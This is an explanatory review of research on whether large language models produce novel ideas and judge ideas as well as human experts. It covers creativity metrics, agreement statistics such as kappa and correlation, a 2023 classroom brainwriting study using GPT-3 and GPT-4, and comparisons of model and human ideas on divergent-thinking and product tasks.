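# Whether large language models offer new perspectives and judge ideas as well as human experts

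## What do novelty, breadth and good judgement mean here, and how are they measured?

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece, which lets them respond to almost any written request. In creative work, people use them to produce ideas, such as a product for students, a new use for a household object or an experiment for a laboratory, and to rate ideas written by people or models. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, describe organisations that use models to screen and rank candidate ideas, and scientific systems that rank research proposals before anyone tests them. Rating matters more now that ideas take so little effort to produce. Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaReward*, argue that the bottleneck in automated research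 has moved from writing proposals to telling which ones are worth executing, that is, carrying out to test their value.

Offering new perspectives and judging ideas belong to two stages of creative work. In the divergence stage, people produce many ideas and put off judging them. In the convergence stage, they rate the ideas and choose a few. A model could be good at one stage and poor at the other. A 2023 classroom study of brainwriting, a group exercise in which people write their ideas down instead of calling them out, tested GPT-3 and GPT-4 at both.

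### Single ideas and sets of ideas

Hennessey and Amabile (2010) report in *Creativity*, a review of the field, that most psychologists agree a creative idea is novel and appropriate, but agree on little else. "Appropriate" here means useful to somebody. Without that condition, a string of random words would count as highly creative. How to measure usefulness depends on the field. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) asked college-age people how likely they were to buy each proposed product and converted the five possible answers into scores from 0 to 1.

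Novelty is how far a single idea differs from what already exists, or from what the rater has seen. *Creative Priming* (2026) uses the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between ideas that are new to the person who has them and ideas that are new in the whole of human history. Nobody can check the whole of human history, so studies compare each idea with a limited set of existing ones, and an idea that is new relative to that set may already exist outside it. Terwiesch and colleagues had customers compare each idea with other products they had seen. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) compares research ideas with the papers the model had just received and, separately, with further papers from a web search.

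Diversity is how much the ideas within a set differ from each other. *CreativityPrism* (2025), a framework for testing models, treats novelty and diversity separately because a model can list many different ideas that are all unoriginal, or repeat one highly original answer.

The usual way to measure diversity starts from embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Embedding similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors *a* and *b*:

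cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A similarity of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and a similarity near 0 means that the texts have little in common. Terwiesch and colleagues illustrate this with three products: an adjustable book holder, an adjustable laptop riser, and a strap that fixes a water bottle to a backpack. The holder and the riser are close together because both are stands that make reading more comfortable, and the strap is far from both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two stands have a similarity of 0.7 to each other and 0.1 to the strap. Subtracting each similarity from 1 gives distances of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. The diversity of the set is the average distance, 0.7.

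Embeddings may pick up writing style as well as content. To test this, Terwiesch and colleagues had a model rephrase all 400 of their ideas. 80 to 90 percent of the difference in diversity between their human and model sets remained, so the measure mostly tracks content. It does not track quality, however. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, measured how much the sentences within a short story differ in meaning, and human readers rated stories with more variation as, if anything, slightly less creative.

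Added coverage means ideas from one source that fall where another source produced none. Novelty and diversity alone don't establish whether a model adds coverage to people's ideas, and a model can do so even if its own set of ideas is narrow. Suppose all possible ideas on a problem fall into nine regions, with people's ideas covering regions 1 to 8 and the model's covering only 7 to 9. A team that replaced its people with the model would gain region 9 but lose regions 1 to 6, whereas a team that kept its people and added the model would gain region 9 and lose nothing.

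The result also depends on the direction of the comparison. In the toy case, the two shared regions are two-thirds of the model's three but only a quarter of the people's eight. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares models' research proposals with the papers that human researchers went on to publish. It computes the match between the two sets' cited literature in both directions and combines the results, so a model cannot score well by staying within one familiar area. Terwiesch and colleagues measure coverage by the distance from each human idea to the nearest model idea. This shows how much of the people's range the model reaches, but it would not change if the model added ideas in region 9, which only the model reaches. Finding added coverage requires looking for model ideas that are far from every human idea. It also requires accounting for the size of the sets, since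 a larger set reaches more regions simply because it contains more ideas.

An idea can also be new without being good. When Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals without knowing who wrote them, the proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper got the worst ratings. Region 9 may be empty because nobody thought of the ideas in it, or because people thought of them and decided not to pursue them.

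### Why researchers average the scores of experts

Researchers cannot measure creativity directly, so they ask people who know the field to judge it. In 1982, the psychologist Teresa Amabile standardised this practice as the consensual assessment technique. It assumes that a product is creative to the extent that expert raters independently agree that it is, as Amabile and Pillemer (2012) explain in *Perspectives on the Social Psychology of Creativity*. The task must be open-ended and must not depend on a special skill that only some participants have. The raters need experience in the field. They work alone, follow their own sense of what is creative, and compare the products with one another instead of with an outside standard. Amabile's guidelines, which *A Decision Tree Based Methodology for Evaluating Creativity in Engineering Design* summarises, also call for a random order and for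 separate ratings of other qualities, such as technical merit and aesthetic appeal. If the raters agree well enough, which usually means a reliability of at least 0.70, the researcher averages their scores for each product.

Averaging helps because each score mixes something that the raters share with something peculiar to one of them, and the peculiar parts partly cancel. In a study of drawings, *Measuring creative imagery abilities*, four trained judges scored the originality of 100 pictures. The correlation between any two judges, on a scale where 1 is perfect, lay between 0.61 and 0.76, with a mean of 0.70. The reliability of all four together was 0.90. A standard formula connects the two figures. For *k* raters whose scores correlate at *r* on average,

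reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 4 × 0.70 / (1 + 3 × 0.70) ≈ 0.90

The threshold of 0.70 is rather low. By the same formula, four raters reach it when their ratings have an average correlation of only 0.37, which means they disagree a good deal.

Experts disagree partly because they look for different things. Lyu and colleagues cite earlier research that identified 26 standards by which people judge creativity, among them novelty, usefulness, enjoyment, technical sophistication, brand and fashion. Two experts who weigh these differently will rank the same ideas differently without either being wrong. They also know different things, so an idea that seems new to one may be familiar to the other. Short descriptions also leave a lot open, above all whether the idea would work.

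How much they disagree varies with the material. When Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people score a small model's answers to questions on facts, mathematics, reasoning and writing, their scores correlated at 0.97 on average. Research ideas are another matter. *Ideation Arena* (2026) reports votes by a panel of 105 researchers who chose the better of two ideas. On the 3,888 comparisons that at least two of them reviewed, they agreed about overall quality 56.8 percent of the time, with ties counting as half, where coin flips would give about 50. (The same paper gives a chance-corrected coefficient of about 0.60, which is hard to square with so low a raw rate unless the two calculations treat ties very differently.)

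So the experts' average is a useful reference point, but it can be wrong about an idea. Averaging cancels individual quirks but doesn't remove errors that the experts share. If every member of a panel overrates fashionable topics, the average will too, even if its reliability is high. High reliability means that another panel of the same kind would probably give similar scores, but it doesn't show whether the ideas would succeed.

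### Correlation, kappa and pairwise accuracy

A model judge is a language model used to score or compare ideas. Researchers check it against experts by calculating how well the two sets of ratings match, and the common metrics measure different things.

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. For scores *x* and *y* with means x̄ and ȳ, Pearson's version is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

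The correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Spearman's version applies the same formula to the ranks of the scores. Correlation doesn't depend on the level or spread of the scores, so adding a point to every score doesn't change a judge's correlation with the experts.

Fleiss' kappa suits several raters who sort ideas into categories, such as "good" and "poor". It corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

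κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

*P* is the share of pairs of raters who agree, averaged over the ideas. *Pₑ* is the share expected by chance, calculated by squaring each category's share of all the ratings and adding the squares. Suppose three raters sort four ideas into good and poor. They all rate one idea good and another poor, and they split two to one on the remaining two. Every pair of raters agrees on the unanimous ideas, and one pair in three agrees on the split ones, so the average *P* is 0.67. Half of all the ratings are "good", so *Pₑ* is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.67 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.33.

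Correcting for chance agreement can lower a score substantially. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 model judges on a standard set of comparisons between chatbot answers, using Cohen's kappa, which is similar to Fleiss' kappa but for two raters. A judge that matched the human verdict 85 percent of the time had a kappa of about 0.48. Part of that drop probably comes from ties, because the 85 percent leaves out the pairs that humans called equal. On finer scales, kappa in its basic form also counts a 4 against a 5 as just as large a disagreement as a 1 against a 5.

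Pairwise accuracy measures how well a judge identifies the better idea in each pair, where one is already known, by some standard, to be better. Xin and colleagues give the judge 1 for scoring the better idea higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for the wrong order, and average over all pairs, so guessing gives 0.50.

An example shows how much these numbers can differ. Experts give five ideas average scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A lenient judge scores the same ideas 4, 4.25, 4.5, 4.75 and 5, and a constant judge gives every idea a 4.

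| | Lenient judge | Constant judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score (experts: 3) | 4.5 | 4 |
| Average size of error | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Correlation with experts | 1.00 | undefined |
| Pairwise accuracy | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Fleiss' kappa, each score a category | 0.07 | −0.33 |

The lenient judge's scores correlate perfectly with the experts' scores but average 1.5 points higher. The judge scores nearly everything higher than experts do (score inflation) and uses only a narrow part of the scale (score compression). It is still as good as the experts at picking the best two of the five ideas, but it is useless for deciding which ideas deserve at least a 4, because it passes all of them.

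The constant judge would give identical scores across a thousand runs, but its scores contain no information about the ideas. Its average error is still slightly lower than the lenient judge's, which is a good reason not to rely on average error alone. The model judge that Tutone and colleagues used came close to this extreme, giving all 100 model-written stories the top score for creativity.

### Repeating itself, agreeing with experts, predicting results

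A model judge can face three tests, and a pass in one is weak evidence about the others.

The easiest test to run is whether a judge gives the same score when it rates the same idea again. Tiwari had two small models from 2024 rate 300 answers three times each on a scale of 0 to 100. One of them, LLaMA-3-8B, gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3 percent of the answers. But its scores had a correlation of 0.275 with the average of the nine human raters and were 23 points too high. Norman and colleagues give the extreme example of a judge that always prefers whichever answer comes first, which would be perfectly consistent. The test is still worth running because a judge that contradicts itself is of little use, but passing it doesn't show that a judge is good.

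Model judges can share a pattern of judgement that human judges do not, so agreement among models does not show that they judge as people do. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human-rights cases, found that three recent models agreed with each other about the comprehensiveness of legal reasoning far more than three human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09 on a chance-corrected scale). Each model correlated only weakly with the average of the humans, between 0.16 and 0.33. These correlations are low partly because the humans barely agreed with each other, which makes their average hard for any judge to match.

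Most studies report how closely a model's judgements agree with those of experts. To interpret that agreement fairly, we need to know how closely a single expert would match the average of the others. Agreement also depends on what is being judged. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature*, one model judge's rank correlation with the average of three doctoral students was 0.68 for novelty relative to the supplied papers and 0.31 for overall quality, though this was based on only 20 ideas.

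The remaining test is whether the judge predicts results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) collects pairs of research ideas from papers that came out after the underlying model's training data ended, and scores a judge on whether it picks the idea that did better in experiments. On ideas about language processing, a specially trained version of GPT-4.1 with access to a paper search was right 64.4 percent of the time, well ahead of the human experts recruited for the study. A judge can only score higher than the experts by disagreeing with them on some pairs, so perfect agreement would have limited it to their score.

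Experiments are expensive, so many studies use earlier signs of success instead. Xin and colleagues use experts' choices when only a proposal exists, peer reviews once there is a paper, and citations later on, though citations also reflect fame and fashion. The ranking of judges depends on which of these is the standard. SciJudge, a model trained on research-related data, had the highest pairwise accuracy of the 23 existing judges in their comparison when the standard was citations, at 60.6 percent. Its accuracy against peer reviews was 51.6 percent, close to guessing. It agreed with experts' choices between a human idea and a model's idea 20 percent of the time.

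## What did a classroom study that tested both questions find?

Shaer, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Brainwriting*, tested language models on both generating and judging ideas in one university course. In February 2023, students used GPT-3 to add to their own ideas for a design project. That June, after the students had chosen their projects, the researchers used GPT-4 to rate the ideas and compared its scores with those of experts and novices.

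The new perspectives came from GPT-3 and the ratings from GPT-4, so we can't know from the study how either model would have done at the other task. Both models are also long out of date. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-3 text-completion models in January 2024, and by April 2026 it had retired GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, from every ChatGPT plan. The results are now historical, but the study is small enough that a reader can check many of its inferences against the published tables.

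### The brainwriting session

In ordinary brainstorming, people call out ideas one at a time. Some hold back for fear of what the others will think, some let the others do the work, and everyone loses time waiting to speak. In brainwriting, everybody writes at the same time, and only then do they read each other's ideas and add new ones. (Researchers have since had language models do this among themselves, as in *The Wisdom of Agent Crowds* (2025).)

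The 16 students, aged 18 to 23, were taking an advanced course on tangible interfaces, which people operate by handling physical objects. They had to design one to support the productivity, creativity and well-being of people who work or study on the move. They formed five teams of three or four, each with a shared online whiteboard. Students first wrote ideas individually, in three-minute rounds, until each had at least six. Each team then had to ask GPT-3 for more ideas, post them on the board, and develop joint ideas from those on the board. The session took 70 minutes.

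The teams in the study produced 148 ideas, of which 97 came from the students alone, 29 from GPT-3 and 22 from both together. The teams differed a lot in how much they took from the model. Team 2 posted 11 of the 29 GPT-3 ideas, while Team 3 posted two.

The students wrote their 97 ideas before using GPT-3, so it had no influence on those ideas, which is a strength of the design. The students did influence GPT-3's ideas, because their thinking shaped the prompts. One team began by asking for a list of tangible interfaces that do not exist yet. Another prompt, which asked for ways to stabilise a portable desk on a bus, already contained the main idea. When a team liked an idea, they asked GPT-3 how people might use it or what functions it could have.

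### What the students felt and what GPT-3 added

Right after the session, the researchers asked the students how GPT-3 had helped or hindered them, and sorted the answers into themes. Eight of the 16 wrote that it gave them a unique or expanded view of the problem and its solutions. Seven said it helped them a good deal with generating ideas. One student said the team had been "focused originally on one niche interpretation of the problem" and ended up with a more varied set of products.

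Five of the 16 called GPT-3 redundant or uncreative. One said that it "didn't come up with anything we didn't", and another got similar results however the team worded its prompts. One complained that it kept suggesting things that already existed, such as Apple Watches. With only 16 people, these shares are very rough. For example, a 95 percent confidence interval around eight out of 16 runs from about 25 to 75 percent.

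At the end of the semester, four students said GPT-3 had affected the direction of their project, and eight said it had helped them reshape or improve their project, for instance by suggesting features. One student called GPT-3 "a nice companion, but not a substitute".

The students also scored the ideas from 1 to 5. For innovation, they gave the joint ideas an average of 4.81, their own 4.31 and GPT-3's 4.25. All the averages in this part of the study are consistent with multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each student gave one score to each group of ideas rather than scoring each idea. The students were also judging their own work in class, and 60 percent of their scores were fives, so the scores are weak evidence of the ideas' quality.

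A student's feeling that GPT-3 offered a new perspective does not establish that it did. The student may credit GPT-3 with an idea that another team had already written down, or that a teammate would have had five minutes later. The researchers had no comparison teams that spent the same time on the same brief without a model, so they could not tell these cases from ones where GPT-3 did add a new perspective. Later studies included this comparison. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, for example, randomly assigned 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble to work with or without AI.

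*When AI Joins the Brainstorm* (La Scala, Berney and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match to the classroom session. In this study, 96 students from 23 groups brainstormed with or without GPT-4o as an extra member. Some groups saw all new ideas immediately, and others worked in rounds, much as in brainwriting. Raters scored the ideas using scales adapted from the classroom study. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's ideas averaged 0.64 for originality and the students' ideas averaged 0.44.

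Yet the students' own ideas did not become more original. In the groups that worked in rounds, they were slightly less original with the model than without it, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, although the interval just reaches zero (−0.51 to 0.01). In the live groups, students with the model wrote fewer ideas. Students who had the model nevertheless gave the system better marks, both for how pleasant it was and for how useful. If they had answered only a questionnaire, the model would have looked like a plain success. (The analysis treats students in the same group as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger than the intervals suggest.)

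*Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Its 75 participants spent ten minutes on ways to reduce food waste, either alone or with GPT-3.5 available on request. A person and the model together did better than a person alone, but participants' own ideas were no better when they had the model. The 16 students' answers would also fit a model that adds ideas without improving people's own, since "ideas we hadn't thought of" describes what was on the board.

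### Where the five projects came from

After the session, each team chose one idea for its semester project, and GPT-3 had contributed to all five.

| Team | Project | From the students | From GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public display on which locals pin good places to work | A platform for rating work spaces | An interactive public display |
| 2 | Pillow that tracks posture and reminds the user to move | – | A smart pillow that detects posture |
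| 3 | Portable desk with stabilisers, relief from motion sickness and a wifi hotspot | A desk that stays stable on bumpy rides | A wireless router inside a portable desk |
| 4 | Plush keychain that releases scents and transmits a heartbeat or squeeze | Several ideas about aromatherapy and paired devices | Several ideas on the same themes |
| 5 | Sleep mask that changes temperature during a journey and vibrates before the user's stop | A wearable that warns of the approaching stop | A temperature-controlled sleep mask |

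This is the study's best evidence that GPT-3 was useful. The model wrote only a fifth of the ideas by itself, yet every team found something in those ideas worth building on. But the course was partly about working with AI, and the instructions told the teams to develop their favourite ideas with GPT-3's help, so every project was likely to show some trace of the model.

The contributions are also of very different sizes. Team 2 took its whole concept from GPT-3. Team 3 took a router, which is a feature of a desk that the students had already thought of. (That team put its project together after the session, so the finished idea was not on its original board.)

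### Different words, or different ideas?

The researchers compared the two sets of ideas more directly by looking at the words in them. They extracted the nouns and adjectives with a language-processing program and used GPT-4 to sort terms into clusters by meaning. The students' words formed 20 clusters and GPT-3's formed 21. Twelve clusters, including digital devices and health, were similar in both sets. Only the students had clusters for vehicles, clothing, food, learning and games. Only GPT-3 had clusters for controls such as buttons and dials, measurements, parts of a display, shapes and signs, and certain work-related terms.

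GPT-3's nine separate clusters are clusters of words, so they are not necessarily nine areas that the students missed. If a student proposed a lamp that clips onto a train seat, and GPT-3 proposed the same lamp with a dial five centimetres in diameter, the dial and the measurement would show up as new clusters even though the idea was the same. If anything, the students' separate clusters look more like different situations and GPT-3's more like extra detail. Vehicles were missing from GPT-3's clusters even though the brief was about people on the move, but a set of 29 ideas will naturally leave out more than a set of 97.

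A second comparison used Latent Personal Analysis, a method that finds the words whose frequency sets one text apart from a larger body of text. Let *D*(*x*) be the share of word *x* among all the nouns in GPT-3's ideas, and *C*(*x*) the average of its shares in GPT-3's and the students' ideas. The word's contribution to the difference is

(D(x) − C(x)) × log₂(D(x) / C(x))

Suppose "device" makes up 6 percent of GPT-3's nouns and 2 percent of the students' (these numbers are invented). Then *C* is 4 percent, and the word's contribution is 0.02 × log₂ 1.5, or about 0.012. A word that both use equally often contributes nothing. The words with the largest contributions make up GPT-3's "signature", with a plus sign if GPT-3 uses the word more often than the students and a minus sign if it uses it less often.

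GPT-3 wrote "user" where the students wrote "people". It also used "device", "surface", "light", "posture" and "wrist" more than the students did, and "wearable", "screen", "space", "time" and "app" less. Some of these differences may reflect different content, such as fewer apps and screens. Shaer and colleagues note that beginners in this field tend to fall back on phone apps and screens, so a push away from them would be useful. Other differences are probably just in wording, since a device on the wrist is a wearable.

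The signature also depends on who prompted GPT-3. Team 2, which ended up with the posture pillow, supplied 11 of the 29 GPT-3 ideas, and its interests may explain some of the mentions of posture. The extra detail also reflects the prompting, as the researchers say in part, because the students often asked GPT-3 for details.

None of this measures how much GPT-3's ideas covered that the students' ideas did not. Measuring that would require comparing each of GPT-3's 29 ideas with the closest of the students' 97, which two people could do by hand in an afternoon. Three years later, Terwiesch and colleagues compared whole ideas rather than their vocabulary.

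### How the researchers built the GPT-4 rating engine

For the convergence stage, the researchers wanted a tool that could point a team to its most promising ideas and flag those not worth pursuing. They started from an existing framework with four criteria: novelty, workability, relevance and specificity. They kept relevance, renamed novelty "innovation", and dropped workability and specificity as less important at an early stage. They added insightfulness, meaning that the idea reflects a deep and nuanced understanding of the problem. Each criterion had a scale from 1 to 5.

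The definitions took several steps:

1. The researchers drafted a description of each criterion and of what each score from 1 to 5 meant.
2. Three researchers in human–computer interaction rated a small sample of ideas independently with these drafts.
3. The group discussed the disagreements and settled on shared definitions.
4. GPT-4 scored a sample with the new definitions and explained each score. The researchers picked adjectives and nouns out of its explanations and wrote them into the definitions.
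5. They went through this procedure about three times per scale, until the five levels were clearly distinct.

A short program then sent the ideas to GPT-4 with the finished prompt and collected three scores per idea, along with a written justification. Every repetition started a fresh conversation, so GPT-4 could not refer to its earlier scores.

The fourth step is a problem for the comparison with people because the experts and novices later worked from the same definitions as GPT-4, and those definitions contained GPT-4's own vocabulary for good and bad ideas. That could have brought the human ratings closer to the model's. Amabile's technique avoids this influence by leaving the standard to the experts. But shared definitions make sure that everyone is rating the same quality, and without them a low correlation would have been hard to interpret.

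### How GPT-4's scores compared with people's

The human raters were experts in human–computer interaction and six novices. The novices were students who had finished a course in the field but were not in this class. Both groups saw the ideas in random order, with no indication of who or what had written them.

GPT-4's ratings were moderately consistent from run to run. The researchers ran it 30 times and got 29 complete sets of ratings, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 for relevance, 0.40 for innovation and 0.49 for insightfulness. Kappa counts a 4 and a 5 as a full disagreement, so the ratings may have been closer than these values suggest. The researchers averaged all the runs before comparing GPT-4 with people, which removes much of the noise. A single run would give less stable scores and probably somewhat lower agreement with experts.

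The averages show how generous GPT-4 was:

| | Experts | Novices | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ideas: relevance | 3.57 | 3.38 | 4.19 |
| All ideas: innovation | 2.79 | 3.11 | 3.72 |
| All ideas: insightfulness | 3.01 | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| Team 5's mask: relevance | 3.00 | 3.33 | 4.57 |
| Team 5's mask: innovation | 2.00 | 3.83 | 4.93 |
| Team 5's mask: insightfulness | 2.25 | 3.17 | 4.33 |

GPT-4 scored the ideas higher than the experts did on all three criteria, with the widest gap, almost a point, on innovation. It gave only one idea a score of 1. This is an early example of score inflation, which researchers also find in newer LLM judges. Shaer and colleagues describe the experts as more critical than the novices, but this is true only for innovation and insightfulness, not relevance.

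A judge who scores generously can still rank ideas correctly, so the researchers added up each idea's average scores on the three criteria and correlated the totals. GPT-4's totals correlated at 0.556 with the experts' and 0.547 with the novices', while the two human groups' totals correlated at 0.602. GPT-4 therefore agreed moderately with the experts, slightly less than the novices did.

That small difference could be due to chance, however. With 148 ideas, the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.556 runs from about 0.43 to 0.66, which includes the novices' 0.602. The study therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4 or a group of six students is the better substitute for experts. It also doesn't show how well GPT-4 recognises new ideas in particular, because the totals combine innovation with relevance and insightfulness. A judge could reach a decent correlation mostly by noticing which ideas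 were barely related to the brief.

1 is also not the right ceiling for these correlations, because the researchers describe the experts' consistency as medium to low. If the experts' scores had a hypothetical correlation of 0.30 with each other, the average of three experts would have a reliability of 0.56. Even a judge that captured everything the experts had in common would correlate with their average at √0.56, or 0.75. A correlation of 0.556 looks better against that ceiling than against 1.

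GPT-4 seemed more useful for spotting the worst ideas than for finding the best, though the evidence comes from only eight ideas. Of the four that the experts ranked lowest, three were among the bottom six of 148 on GPT-4's list, which would happen by chance less than once in 5,000 tries. The fourth was in the middle. Of the experts' top four, one was second on GPT-4's list, but the researchers say only that the other three were in its top half, where any idea has an even chance of being.

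### The experts and the sleep mask

GPT-4 and the experts disagreed most about Team 5's sleep mask. GPT-4's innovation scores for it averaged 4.93, with a 5 in nearly every run, while the experts' scores averaged 2.00. The novices' average was 3.83, which tied with Team 4's keychain for their highest innovation score among the chosen projects.

Shaer and colleagues recruited four experts, one of whom rated only some of the ideas, and they state that they report the ratings of the three who rated everything. But the table of chosen projects contains expert averages such as 3.75 and 2.25, which three whole-number ratings cannot produce. The averages for Teams 1, 2 and 5 fit four experts, and those for Teams 3 and 4 fit three. Some of the totals used for the experts' ranking, such as 12.5 and 5.25, don't fit three whole-number raters either. The fourth expert's partial ratings therefore seem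 to have been included in the ranking, and perhaps in the correlation of 0.556. The number of experts varies by idea, though the effect is probably small.

We can also work out the experts' individual scores for the mask from the printed averages and standard deviations. For innovation, the only four whole numbers that fit are 1, 2, 2 and 3. No expert rated the mask as more than middling, and leaving out any one of them would keep the average between 1.67 and 2.33, so the disagreement with GPT-4 doesn't depend on a single expert's score. One possible explanation is that the experts knew of similar products, while GPT-4 and the novices reacted to an unusual combination of features, but we can't confirm this from the scores alone.

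For relevance, the only expert scores that fit are 1, 2, 4 and 5. The four experts therefore disagreed widely on whether a sleep mask for commuters answers a brief about working and studying on the move. Their average was 3.00, but none of them gave a 3. GPT-4's score of 4.57 is close to two of the experts' scores and far from the other two, so it makes little sense to call it right or wrong.

### Would GPT-4 have thrown away good ideas?

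The teams never saw GPT-4's ratings, but the researchers meant the rating engine to be used during sessions. Shaer, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Enhancing Ideation through Collaborative Group-AI Brainwriting*, describe a browser prototype that shows a team three scores for an idea, with an explanation of each, as one more opinion to discuss. Such a tool could do harm by leading a team to drop a good idea. The researchers find it encouraging that GPT-4 rated none of the five chosen projects low, and conclude that teams could safely have discarded the ideas it rated low.

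Five projects are too few to support that conclusion. If a team discarded the lowest-rated quarter of the 148 ideas, five ideas picked at random would all be kept about 23 percent of the time (roughly 0.75 multiplied by itself five times), even if the ratings had nothing to do with quality. Stronger evidence in GPT-4's favour is that it gave all five projects total scores above its average for all ideas. If half the ideas lie above the average, that would happen by chance only about 3 percent of the time. So GPT-4's ratings did overlap with the students' preferences.

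The experts rated four of the five projects the students chose above their own average, but gave the mask a total of 7.25 against an average of 9.37. GPT-4 gave the mask 13.83 out of 15, its highest total for any of the five. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that GPT-4 never rated an idea high when experts had rated it low, unless "low" means only the very bottom of the list.

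Above all, the argument considers only ideas that the teams kept. A filter does harm when it removes good ideas, and this comparison would miss any good idea that both the students and GPT-4 passed over. To find such ideas, the researchers would have had to count how many of GPT-4's lowest-ranked ideas the experts liked. They had the ratings to do this for all 148 ideas, but the comparison they describe starts from the top four and bottom four ideas on the experts' list.

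## Are models' ideas better and newer than people's, taken one at a time?

The classroom study produced only 29 ideas from GPT-3 alone, and the students' prompts shaped them. A cleaner comparison gives people and a model the same task separately and doesn't tell raters which ideas came from the model. Psychologists ran some of the first such comparisons with tests of divergent thinking, the ability to find many different answers to an open question.

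### New uses for a rope

The best known of these tests is the Alternative Uses Task. Test-takers list creative uses for an everyday object, such as a brick, that few people would think of. Human raters can score the answers, or a program can measure the semantic distance between the object and each answer (1 minus their embedding similarity). The program is fast and consistent, but it gives a high score to any answer that has little to do with the object, including nonsense.

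For *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, Koivisto and Grassini (2023) asked 256 people and three chatbots (Copy.ai and two versions of ChatGPT) in spring 2023 for creative uses for a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. People had 30 seconds for each object. Each chatbot did the test 11 times and was told to give about as many ideas as people did, in one to three words each. Six raters, who did not know that chatbots were involved, scored the answers for creativity from 1 to 5. The chatbots averaged 2.91 and the people 2.47. When only the best answer to each object counted, the chatbots averaged 3.61 and the people 3.18. Part of the gap came from the 7 percent of human trials in which even the best answer scored below 2, which never happened in a chatbot trial.

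The title refers to the highest scores, most of which went to people. But 256 people tried each object, against 33 chatbot sessions, and the larger group will usually contain the highest score. If people and chatbots had been equally good, a person would have come top on any given object 89 percent of the time (256 out of 289). In the human ratings, people came top on three of the four objects, about what equal ability would produce. The study gives little reason to think that the best people were better at the task than the chatbots.

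Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They compared 151 people with 151 sessions of GPT-4 on three tests, including the Alternative Uses Task, and GPT-4 was more original on average in all three. The conclusions differ mainly because Hubert and colleagues compared averages, while Koivisto and Grassini also looked at the top scores. On one test, which asks for ten nouns as unrelated as possible, GPT-4 averaged 84.6 and people averaged 77.0, with a standard deviation of 6.1 among the people. If people's scores followed a bell curve, about one person in nine would have beaten GPT-4's average.

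Hubert and colleagues also scored originality using only software, which they note does not measure usefulness. GPT-4 may also have benefited from giving longer answers. Its alternative uses averaged 15 words, compared with three for people's, and Koivisto and Grassini had noticed that just adding "DIY" to an answer raised its semantic distance. Average scores also don't show how often answers were repeated. The word "elephant" appeared 98 times in GPT-4's 151 lists of nouns.

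The 2023 experiment gave people only 30 seconds per object to think and type. Carolus, Koch and Feng (2025), in *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, repeated it with 50 people and gave another 50 two minutes per object, with new instructions that asked for many ideas as well as good ones. In the second group, people's best answers caught up with the chatbots' best, though their average answers did not. Across the whole study, the highest rating for both people and chatbots was 5. Carolus and colleagues add that the models' training data probably included other people's answers to this well-known test, in which case a good score may partly reflect memory.

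### Products for students

An idea for a product that will sell has to meet a harder standard than a surprising use for a candle. Terwiesch and colleagues randomly drew 200 human ideas from several hundred proposed in a 2021 course at a US business school, where 50 students were asked for physical products for college students that could sell for 50 dollars or less. One idea from such a class was a high-heeled shoe with a heel that folds away for walking. In May 2023 the researchers gave GPT-4 the same assignment and collected 200 more ideas, 100 without giving it any examples and 100 after showing it six ideas that had done well in earlier classes.

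The students came up with their ideas in 2021, so they could not have used ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022. But the study compares business students with a 2023 model, so it doesn't cover professional designers or current models.

College-age Americans then rated all 400 ideas, about 20 people to each idea, without knowing the source. A separate panel rated novelty.

| | Students | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, six examples |
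|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Average purchase intent | 40.4% | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| Ideas among the top 40 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Average rated novelty | 40.6% | 36.7% | 36.1% |

The purchase-intent percentages are scores on a scale rather than the share of people who would buy. A score of 50 means "might or might not purchase", and the average GPT-4 idea scored just below that. GPT-4's ideas still clearly outscored the students'. The 95 percent interval for their lead was 3 to 9 points for ideas written without examples and 6 to 12 points for ideas written with them. It is less certain that the examples helped, because the interval for the difference between the two sets of GPT-4 ideas just includes zero.

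A company that collects hundreds of ideas will develop only a few, so the best ones matter more than the average. GPT-4's lead over the students was even larger among the best ideas. GPT-4 and the students contributed the same number of ideas, but GPT-4 wrote 35 of the 40 with the highest purchase intent and the students wrote the other five.

GPT-4's ideas might have scored higher because they were better written. To test this, the researchers had a version of GPT-4 rewrite each of the 200 student ideas in the style of the model's ideas, and had new raters score the originals and the rewrites. No rater saw both versions of an idea. Rewriting raised purchase intent by 0.9 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.3. Even the top of that interval is well below the 6 to 9 points that separated the students from GPT-4, so the students' ideas themselves were less attractive. Terwiesch and colleagues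 add that their students had been through selective admissions and had training in pitching, so rewriting might help other people more.

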